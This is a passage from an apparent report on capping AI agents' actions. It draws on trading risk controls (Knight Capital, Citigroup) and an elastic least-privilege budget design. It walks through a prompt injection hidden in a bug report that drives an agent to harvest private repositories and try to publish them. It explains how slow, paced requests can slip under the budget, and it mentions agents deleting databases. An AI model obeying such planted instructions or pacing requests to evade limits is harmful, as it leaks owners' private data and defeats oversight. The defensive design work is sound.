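Article 15 doesn't set values for the limits, so each firm chooses its own. It also doesn't specify a period for the message limit, so that limit is a rate limit only if the firm counts messages per second or per minute.

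The maximum order value caps only each individual call, so the market and credit risk limits have to restrict the total. A firm bases these limits on its capital, strategy and risk tolerance, among other things, and must block orders that would compromise its own risk thresholds. Where appropriate, it applies these controls to individual clients, traders or desks as well as to the whole firm.

The firm must also count every order towards its pre-trade limits as soon as it sends the order. This works much like a reservation, and it stops a program from sending hundreds of orders while the first ones are still waiting to trade.

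The execution throttle is stricter than a token bucket, which refills by itself. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A throttle set at 30 would have stopped Anthropic's deletion agent after 30 workloads. However, a strategy doing legitimate work also stays off after reaching the limit until someone turns it back on.

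Better Regulation's *Article 15 Pre-trade controls on order entry*, an entry in a legal database, lists no known changes to the EU rule since it took effect on January 3, 2018. The UK kept the same controls when it left the EU. In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, published guidance on applying them. According to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS, firms must have hard blocks, which refuse an order, and ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks, which only warn the trader. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* adds that firms should check cumulative totals, so that nobody can get round a limit by splitting one order into many.

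### The American rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule in November 2010. The rule applies to brokers that can send orders to an exchange, for themselves or for customers.

*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) focuses on total exposure. It requires a broker to have controls that reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold. If a customer has a $50 million threshold and has already used $49 million, the broker must refuse a new $2 million order, even if the order looks ordinary.

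The controls must also reject orders with the wrong price or size, judged individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The rule doesn't mention a message limit or an execution throttle, so of the two rules only the European one explicitly requires limits on all three of count, rate and impact.

The broker must keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer who trades through the broker can't set or switch off the limits on that trading. Operators likewise put an agent's gateway outside the agent so that the agent can't change its own limits.

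### Knight Capital: 212 orders and 4 million trades

Knight Capital Americas was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's router took in customers' "parent" orders and split each one into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. It went wrong in several steps:

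1. Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the router's servers.
2. Power Peg used to count the shares it had bought or sold, and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. No second person checked.
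4. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. When orders with that switch arrived on August 1, the eighth server ran the old function, which no longer knew when to stop.

The router turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders. In about 45 minutes it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, owed about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74, and lost more than $460 million.

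The average trade was only about 100 shares, so a maximum order size would have been almost useless. A firm-wide rate limit might not have helped much either, since a broker with a tenth of the market has to allow a very high rate. The number of trades per parent order was abnormal, at about 19,000. A count limit for each parent order would probably have stopped the router within seconds, as would a check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The SEC lists that check among the missing controls.

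Knight also had no firm-wide capital threshold that could block orders automatically. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit would have taken effect almost at once.

A limit's effect also depends on whether it measures gross or net positions. The limit on Knight's account applied to the gross position, which was the $3.5 billion of stock it owned plus the $3.15 billion it owed, or $6.65 billion. Subtracting one from the other would have given only $350 million, even though the two sides were in different stocks and a gain on one would not necessarily offset a loss on the other.

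Knight relied on people to catch what its limits missed. Its monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades, didn't show the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the Power Peg error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that worked, which made Power Peg run on those servers too.

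One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they lost too much, so the firm knew how to build a better control. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Citigroup: a $58 million sale entered as $444 billion

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the second field and created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

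FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, traces what happened to those orders:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system didn't accept others | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended others after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
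| The rest could keep trading until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The last four values add up to $1.4 billion less than the first. Citigroup sold that amount, so the FCA presumably left it out of the remainder. The sale was 24 times what the trader had intended and cost Citigroup $48 million. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes.

The hard blocks applied to each order separately. One cancelled any order above $2 billion, and another any order above 200 million shares. A $2 billion cap on each of 349 orders allows a basket of up to $698 billion, far more than the mistaken one. A limit on the basket's total would have fixed this. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident, but nobody had added one in London.

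After the accident, Citigroup applied its $4 billion basket limit to London and lowered the cap on each order from $2 billion to $250 million. The basket limit would easily have stopped this mistake, but it would not have stopped an extra zero that turned the intended $58 million sale into $580 million, because the limit is 69 times the size of that sale.

The loss was limited because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads an order over the day. It sold about $100 million a minute. The trader noticed a strange position at 9:07, eleven minutes after placing the order, and cancelled the order about three and a half minutes later. If the algorithm had sent the whole order at once, the trader would have noticed too late to cancel any of it.

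### Why the warnings didn't work

Citigroup's software produced 711 warnings about the basket before any order reached the market. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's banking regulator, 65 came from hard blocks and the rest from soft ones. They all appeared in one window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings with one click, which the window allowed without scrolling.

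The most useful warning was near the bottom of the list. A soft block applied to baskets above $100 million, but the software couldn't get the price data it needed, so it displayed only a message that it couldn't find the total value. Because of the same missing data, the software used −1 in place of the index price elsewhere on the screen. This misled the trader, because the value field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale.

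Better design would have helped, but perhaps not enough. After the 711 warnings, a second window showed the remaining orders and their total value, about $196 billion. This single figure was correct and obviously absurd, but the trader still clicked "OK".

Habit probably played a part. After a smaller incident in 2020, another Citigroup trader said the warning window often appeared because of problems with data and price limits. That year, the bank's auditors also found that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override soft blocks. Anthropic's users showed the same tendency when they approved an agent's requests.

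The people meant to watch the trading didn't stop the order either. The team responsible was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about large orders. Some of the desk's staff were phoning colleagues and reading the news to find out why the market had fallen. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket, and followed it up four hours later.

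The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. The case is unusually clear evidence about limits because hard and soft blocks were tested by the same mistake at the same moment. The hard blocks stopped everything they covered, while the soft ones stopped nothing. Soft blocks may still catch ordinary slips, which wouldn't appear in a regulator's notice about an accident, but an operator shouldn't count on them to stop the worst case.

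### How a large legitimate order gets through

Trading firms also have busy days, and the rules give them two ways to cope.

A firm can fit its limits to the client and the instrument. A limit that suits a pension fund trading a large company's shares would be far too loose for a small client or a rarely traded stock. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that lets clients trade through its own connection to base their limits on initial checks, which the firm reviews periodically. Article 15 also requires firms to adjust their risk limits as prices and market activity change.

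Citigroup's case shows the risk of adjusting a limit and then not reviewing it. One of the bank's controls suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved 5% since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, the bank raised this limit to 15%. The change was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed it for over two years, and on the day of the accident the control suspended only eight orders. An expiry date on the higher limit would have avoided this.

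Who can change a limit also matters. In the 14 months to February 2021, Citigroup's derivatives traders changed the maximum size in their quoting system about 985 times without the bank's required approval. Only 31 of these changes are recorded as increases. Still, a limit hardly restricts people who can change it themselves, and the same would be true of an agent with access to its gateway's settings.

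The second way is an override. If a hard block stops an order that the firm still wants to send, Article 15 allows an exception under these conditions:

- It applies to one specific trade.
- It is temporary, and the circumstances are exceptional.
- The risk management function verifies it.
- A designated individual authorises it.

Under this rule, the person who made the mistake can't approve the order alone, as they could by dismissing a soft block. Someone from risk management who saw a $196 billion sale from a desk that had meant to sell $58 million would very likely have asked questions.

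The same procedure could work for the refund agent during a product recall. The agent would submit the list of 120 customers with the total cost, one person would check it against the recall, and another would release only the refunds on that list. Each exception takes up two people's time, so this only works if the ordinary limits are high enough that exceptions are rare.

A limit can also do damage when it stops only half of a job. In May 2018, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price to move a client's holding from another bank. The two orders should have cancelled out, but the exchange rejected both because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff saw only the rejected purchase, so they split it in two and got 2 million shares through before the close, with no matching sale. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup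 lost $2.7 million.

Agents' tasks often contain linked actions like these. An agent that changes a customer's flight may cancel the old booking and then find that making the new one would exceed its budget. The gateway should reserve enough budget for both actions before it allows either.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

Three features of trading make these limits easier to apply than they would be for most agents.

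A trading firm can instantly calculate the value of an order before sending it by multiplying quantity by price. Order value is a cautious measure of impact because the loss can be much smaller. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, and Citigroup lost about 3% of the value of what it sold. A gateway has no equivalent number for deleting a database or emailing a customer list. Citigroup's missing price data suggests that if a gateway can't work out the impact of an agent's action, it should refuse the action or ask a person, rather than let it through with a warning.

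**Traders can usually reverse a position.** A firm that buys shares by mistake can sell them again and lose only the difference in price and the cost of trading. Reversing a large mistake is rarely free. Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading in 37 stocks, whose prices moved by more than 10%. But PocketOS could not have bought back its database. Purchases and sales of the same stock also offset each other, so a firm can limit its net position. When an agent deletes one customer's records, restoring another's does not cancel the harm.

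**An exchange can notice a problem that the sender has missed**, because it sees every message sent to it. In May 2021, an exchange spotted Citigroup sending about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The bank had switched off a check that seemed redundant, and a software bug had disabled three others with it, including the one that detects duplicates. The bank's own monitors got no alert because the control that should have sent it was off. By the time staff stopped the program, it had generated 1,066,493 orders.

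FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have their own controls too, including mechanisms to manage sharp price swings. Exchange-wide controls matter because Article 15 limits each firm separately, and many firms' programs can sell on the same signal, much as the simulated purchasing agents all bought on one price alert. An AI agent's calls, however, usually go to many unrelated services. A hosting company sees the deletions and an email provider sees the messages, but neither can see how the agent's actions add up.

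Payments are the agent tasks most like trading. A refund or supplier order has an amount, the company can sometimes get the money back, and a single payment provider may handle all of them. An operator could copy the trading rules almost directly, with a cap on each payment, caps on the total for each agent and for the company, and a shutdown that only a person can reverse. For deletions and disclosures, an operator could copy only the rules that don't depend on a monetary value: limits on count and rate, hard blocks instead of warnings, and an override that the agent can't approve.

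## Elastic least privilege: a budget that makes bursts dearer

A gateway can also charge an agent for every minute it holds access, whether or not the agent uses it. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa proposed this in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (October 2026). Least privilege is the long-standing security principle that a person or program should have only the access its job requires. In the elastic version, an agent starts with very little access, leases more when a task needs it, and pays from a budget that refills. Repeated requests raise the price, so a burst soon becomes expensive. Nobody has tested the design in deployment.

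The proposal addresses the problem that fixed access can be too broad for one task and too narrow for the next. A coding assistant that holds a classic GitHub token can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository (a project's store of code) that its user can open. To summarise the bug reports in one repository, it needs only two tools that read. Anyone who hides an instruction in a public bug report could get the assistant to misuse the rest of its access. A token restricted to reading that repository would prevent this attack, but the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires write access.

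### Baseline, envelope and ceiling

A program called the issuer, which runs outside the agent, grants and withdraws access. It works with three boundaries:

- The baseline is the access an agent always has, at no cost.
- The envelope is the most the agent may lease unless its owner changes the policy.
- The ceiling is a set of operations and combinations that the issuer refuses whatever the budget.

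The ceiling in the paper's example forbids deleting a repository or changing its settings. It also forbids one session from combining untrusted input, private data and a way to change or send something outside. An agent with all three could read a hostile instruction, collect private code and publish it.

The issuer records these properties for the whole session, because an agent that has read a private file still has the contents in its context after the access ends. The agent can't clear the record by opening a new session, since the issuer creates sessions only when the owner starts a task. Sub-agents also inherit the record.

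This rule also blocks legitimate work. An agent that has read public bug reports can't copy private code into a public repository, even if its user wants it to. The owner has to approve an exception, or a trusted program has to clean the material and hand it to a separate session.

### The price of a minute

The issuer calculates a price per minute for everything the agent holds above its baseline:

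ρ = s × (sum over all leases of h × w)

**Power, w,** is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering (changing settings or other people's access). More powerful leases are shorter, lasting up to 60 minutes for reading, 20 for writing and just under 7 for administering.

**Stiffness, s,** rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of the combination already present, then s = 1 ÷ (1 − φ). For a combination of three properties, s is 1.5 when the session has one of them and 3 when it has two. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third. Stiffness multiplies the price of every lease, so a request that adds a second property doubles the price of the leases the agent already holds.

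**Hardening, h,** rises with recent requests:

h = 1 + λ × (sum over earlier requests of 2^(−minutes since the request ÷ T))

In the example, λ is 0.25 and the half-life T is 30 minutes, so a request made a moment ago adds 0.25 to the factor for the next request, and one made half an hour ago adds 0.125. Refused requests count too. The issuer fixes h when it grants a lease, so later requests don't change the hardening on that lease.

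Parkinson and colleagues concede that the absolute values are arbitrary. The order of the values is easier to defend, because GitHub and Amazon already rank operations similarly.

### The budget and a build fix

The budget b works like a token bucket that drains continuously:

change in b per minute = r − ρ

In the example, the refill rate r is 5 units a minute and the capacity is 600. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws every lease, which brings the cost to zero and lets the budget refill.

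The issuer grants a request only if the budget could pay the new total price for ten minutes without any refill:

b ≥ 10 × ρ′

Here ρ′ is the price per minute after the grant. If the budget falls short, the issuer sends the request to the owner. An owner who approves it adds just enough credit for that access, and the agent can't spend the credit on anything else.

Suppose an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Its baseline lets it read public bug reports, so the session already includes untrusted input.

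1. **Minute 40.** The agent leases read access to the code. The price is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute.
2. **Minute 46.** It has found the fault and asks for write access. Writing to a public repository adds a second property, so s rises to 3. The earlier request raises h to 1.22 for the new lease. The total is 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute.
3. **Minute 52.** It has saved the fix and releases both leases. The task has cost 93 units.

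Leasing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units and left the agent with write access for more than three times as long. The agent sees these charges before it chooses, along with the charge for access it holds but isn't using.

The budget itself falls by only about 54 units, because it refills while the agent works. It doesn't fall during the first six minutes, because reading uses units more slowly than the refill adds them. So while the budget is full, holding a lease that uses units this slowly doesn't lower it, and the agent gains little by releasing the lease.

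### A hostile burst, minute by minute

At minute 90, a new session starts in which the agent summarises bug reports in another public repository. One report contains a hidden instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. From minute 92, the agent requests read access to one more private repository every minute. The session now includes untrusted input and private data, so s is 3.

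Parkinson and colleagues give the price after the first and eighth requests, and the other figures follow from their formulas:

| Minute | Request | Hardening for this request | Total price per minute | Budget before the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 1st repository | 1.16 | 3.5 | 600 |
| 93 | 2nd | 1.40 | 7.7 | 600 |
| 95 | 4th | 1.87 | 18.2 | 590 |
| 97 | 6th | 2.56 | 32.1 | 557 |
| 99 | 8th | 2.97 | 49.3 | 494 |
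| 100 | 9th | 3.17 | 58.8 if granted | 450 |

The eighth request needs 493 units and barely passes, but the ninth needs 588 and fails. The issuer sends the ninth to the owner and adds the next 21 requests to the same message, so the owner sees one request for 22 private repositories from an agent meant to summarise bug reports.

Just after minute 110, the budget reaches zero and the issuer withdraws all eight leases. The agent has held each repository for 11 to 18 minutes. At minute 130, the owner still hasn't answered, and the request expires.

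The ceiling, not the budget, stopped the theft. At minute 96, the agent tried to propose a change to the public repository, which would have published the code, and the ceiling blocked the attempt. It blocked another attempt at minute 125, after the leases had ended, because the session still contained private data.

Hardening reduced how much the agent could read. With λ set to zero, the same formulas would have let it lease 13 private repositories instead of eight and roughly doubled the total time it held them.

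The attack also raises the price of later honest work. The budget takes two hours to refill from zero to 600. The agent would normally have enough budget for write access for another build fix within half an hour, but the hostile requests still raise the price. If the 22 queued requests count as well, the agent would have to wait until about minute 180, 70 minutes after the budget ran out, or ask the owner. An attacker could use this to stop an agent from working. Parkinson and colleagues accept the risk because it reduces availability but leaks nothing, and because an empty budget during an unrelated task is a useful warning.

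### What the budget guarantees

Over any period of length t, the budget limits the agent's total authority:

power held × minutes ≤ starting budget + r × t + credit the owner approved

In the example, the limit for one hour without extra credit is 600 + 5 × 60 = 900. That would cover 15 read leases for the whole hour, or fewer once stiffness and hardening raise the price. The limit holds even if an attacker controls the model. It doesn't depend on stiffness or hardening, because any price of at least w per minute would give the same limit.

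The budget limits access, but even brief access can do great harm. The PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds. At the basic rate, holding administrative access for that long uses about 1.4 units of a 600-unit budget. Parkinson and colleagues therefore advise operators to put any power whose misuse can't be undone in the ceiling, or to require approval for each use.

The budget also doesn't count calls. If a shop's agent leases the power to pay refunds for 20 minutes, the lease uses the same amount of budget whether the agent pays one refund or 120. This works well for the product recall, but a runaway agent could issue refunds just as freely. The shop would still need an impact budget on the payments, and probably a rate limit.

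The guarantee assumes that the agent can act only with access the issuer has granted. A token left in a file breaks this assumption, as it did at PocketOS, and so does a tool with its own broad credentials. When the issuer withdraws access, the change also takes time to reach every service, and the agent can exceed the limit during the delay.

### Earlier risk budgets for people

Security researchers have designed similar budgets for people. In December 2004, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, criticised the rules for access to secret documents. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the group wanted the government to decide how many secret documents it could accept losing in a year, then share information up to that level of risk. If the acceptable loss were zero, all work would have to stop.

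JASON also wanted the charge to depend on the type of access. In a passage that The Washington Times (2004) quoted, the group called showing a document once on a secure screen "inherently less risky" than handing over a paper copy. One token would represent the risk of giving an average person with Secret clearance one day's access to one document on screen. But Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007) pointed out in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* that JASON offered no consistent way to calculate the risk of other kinds of access.

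Cheng and colleagues proposed a formula and a line of credit for each employee. Low-risk access would use no credit, very risky access would be forbidden, and anything in between would draw on the employee's credit. The organisation would reward those who achieved the most with the risk they took.

In *Trading in Risk*, Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007) let employees buy and sell risk tokens. An analyst with a promising lead could buy them from a colleague who didn't need them. In their simulations, the market gave more benefit for the same risk than central allocation did, though they assumed rational employees and reasonably good estimates of benefit and damage. They also acknowledged that employees could hoard tokens, collude, or be left unable to work by too small a budget.

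They argued that a cap on tokens limits the damage even if the risk estimates are inaccurate. This is too optimistic, because the cap limits only the number of tokens. If charges are too low, real losses can exceed the limit, as the purchasing simulation showed.

*Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) came closest to the elastic design. Salim and colleagues were thinking of hospitals, where a rigid rule can delay care. An earlier study of eight Norwegian hospitals had found that staff used an emergency override for 17% of all record accesses, too many for anyone to check. The paper replaces the override with a price. In its example, an intern has 200 units a week, and access outside the intern's role costs five times the normal price. A record that costs an authorised colleague 7 units would cost the intern 35, so the intern could open five such records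 a week but couldn't copy the whole database.

They anticipated several problems:

- **Spending before the deadline.** Unused budget expires at the end of each period, so people may go on a "spending spree".
- **Saving too much.** People may avoid access they need in case something more important comes up later.
- **Pricing everything.** Someone has to set a price for every task and estimate how often each person will do it.
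- **Revealing secrets.** A high price can show that a record belongs to someone famous and tempt staff to look.

Salim and colleagues had not tested their scheme on users, so they couldn't say how serious these problems would be.

### How far agents avoid these problems

A budget that refills every minute has no deadline, so the first problem largely disappears. An agent can also compare how much of the budget its options would use before every action without getting tired.

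Pricing is also easier, because the elastic design uses three classes of operation instead of a separate price for each task. But people still have to label which tools and resources involve untrusted input, private data or outside effects. A wrong label is more serious than a wrong price. If someone labels a tool that can send email as having no outside effect, the ceiling will allow the forbidden combination.

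The fourth problem remains, and Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge it. An attacker who controls an agent could use the displayed prices to find the sensitive repositories. Showing only broad price bands might help.

It is also unclear whether agents would respond to prices. Salim and colleagues expected people to save their budget because running out would attract an audit, which an agent has no reason to fear. An agent might ignore the prices, or save so much that it doesn't finish the task. Parkinson and colleagues cite tests in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases, so there is room for improvement. They propose comparing agents that get no information, an instruction to prefer low privilege, visible prices alone, or visible prices with an enforced budget. If visible prices alone worked, developers could add them to existing tools with little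 effort.

### Honest bursts and hostile ones

Parkinson and colleagues name two causes of bursts, temporary faults and hostile loops. The most difficult problem is that the hardening formula treats them alike.

Suppose the agent fixing the build asks for write access while the issuer has a fault. The agent retries every second, and the issuer records each request but fails to grant it. After 21 failed requests, the next would need about 610 units, more than a full budget holds. Even half an hour after the fault ends, write access would use nearly three times as many units as usual, although the agent did nothing wrong and gained no access.

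An honest agent can limit how much budget each attempt uses by waiting longer between attempts. If it waits 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 minutes, the hardening factor on the sixth attempt is only about 1.8. Unfortunately, an attacker can wait too. An agent that leases one private repository every three minutes and releases it after one minute never uses budget faster than it refills, so it could read all 48 private repositories in the example in under two and a half hours. The budget would hardly slow it, though the ceiling would still stop it from publishing them.

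Three features of the design are meant to limit the burden on honest agents. Requests use less of the budget again once the burst ends. A request that exceeds the agent's remaining budget goes to the owner instead of failing, so honest work is delayed but not lost. If an agent needs the same access in task after task, the owner can add it to the baseline, where it uses none of the budget.

This is reasonable for occasional faults during working hours. At night, nobody may be there to answer, so the delay could last until morning. The reply also depends on the owner's judgement. A request for 22 private repositories during a summary of bug reports is obviously suspicious, but an attacker could make a smaller request look routine. Parkinson and colleagues want the issuer to write the explanation from its own records, since a hostile instruction could control what the agent says. They also suggest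 measuring how often owners approve malicious requests.

The values of λ and T are left to future research. To choose them, an operator would replay recorded honest and hostile runs and look for values at which honest tasks are rarely escalated to the owner but attacks exhaust the budget early. Such values may not exist if the two kinds of run are too similar.

The issuer could leave repeated requests for the same access out of the hardening sum, because granting one gives the agent no more than the first request would have. An agent that retries after a fault asks for the same access each time, while the agent in the attack asked for a different repository every minute, so this change to the formula would spare most honest retries and still make the attack harder. A separate rate limit could protect the issuer from being flooded with repeated requests. The change wouldn't help an agent with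 a legitimate reason to read 30 private repositories in half an hour, such as a search for a leaked password, and the owner would have to approve that job in advance.
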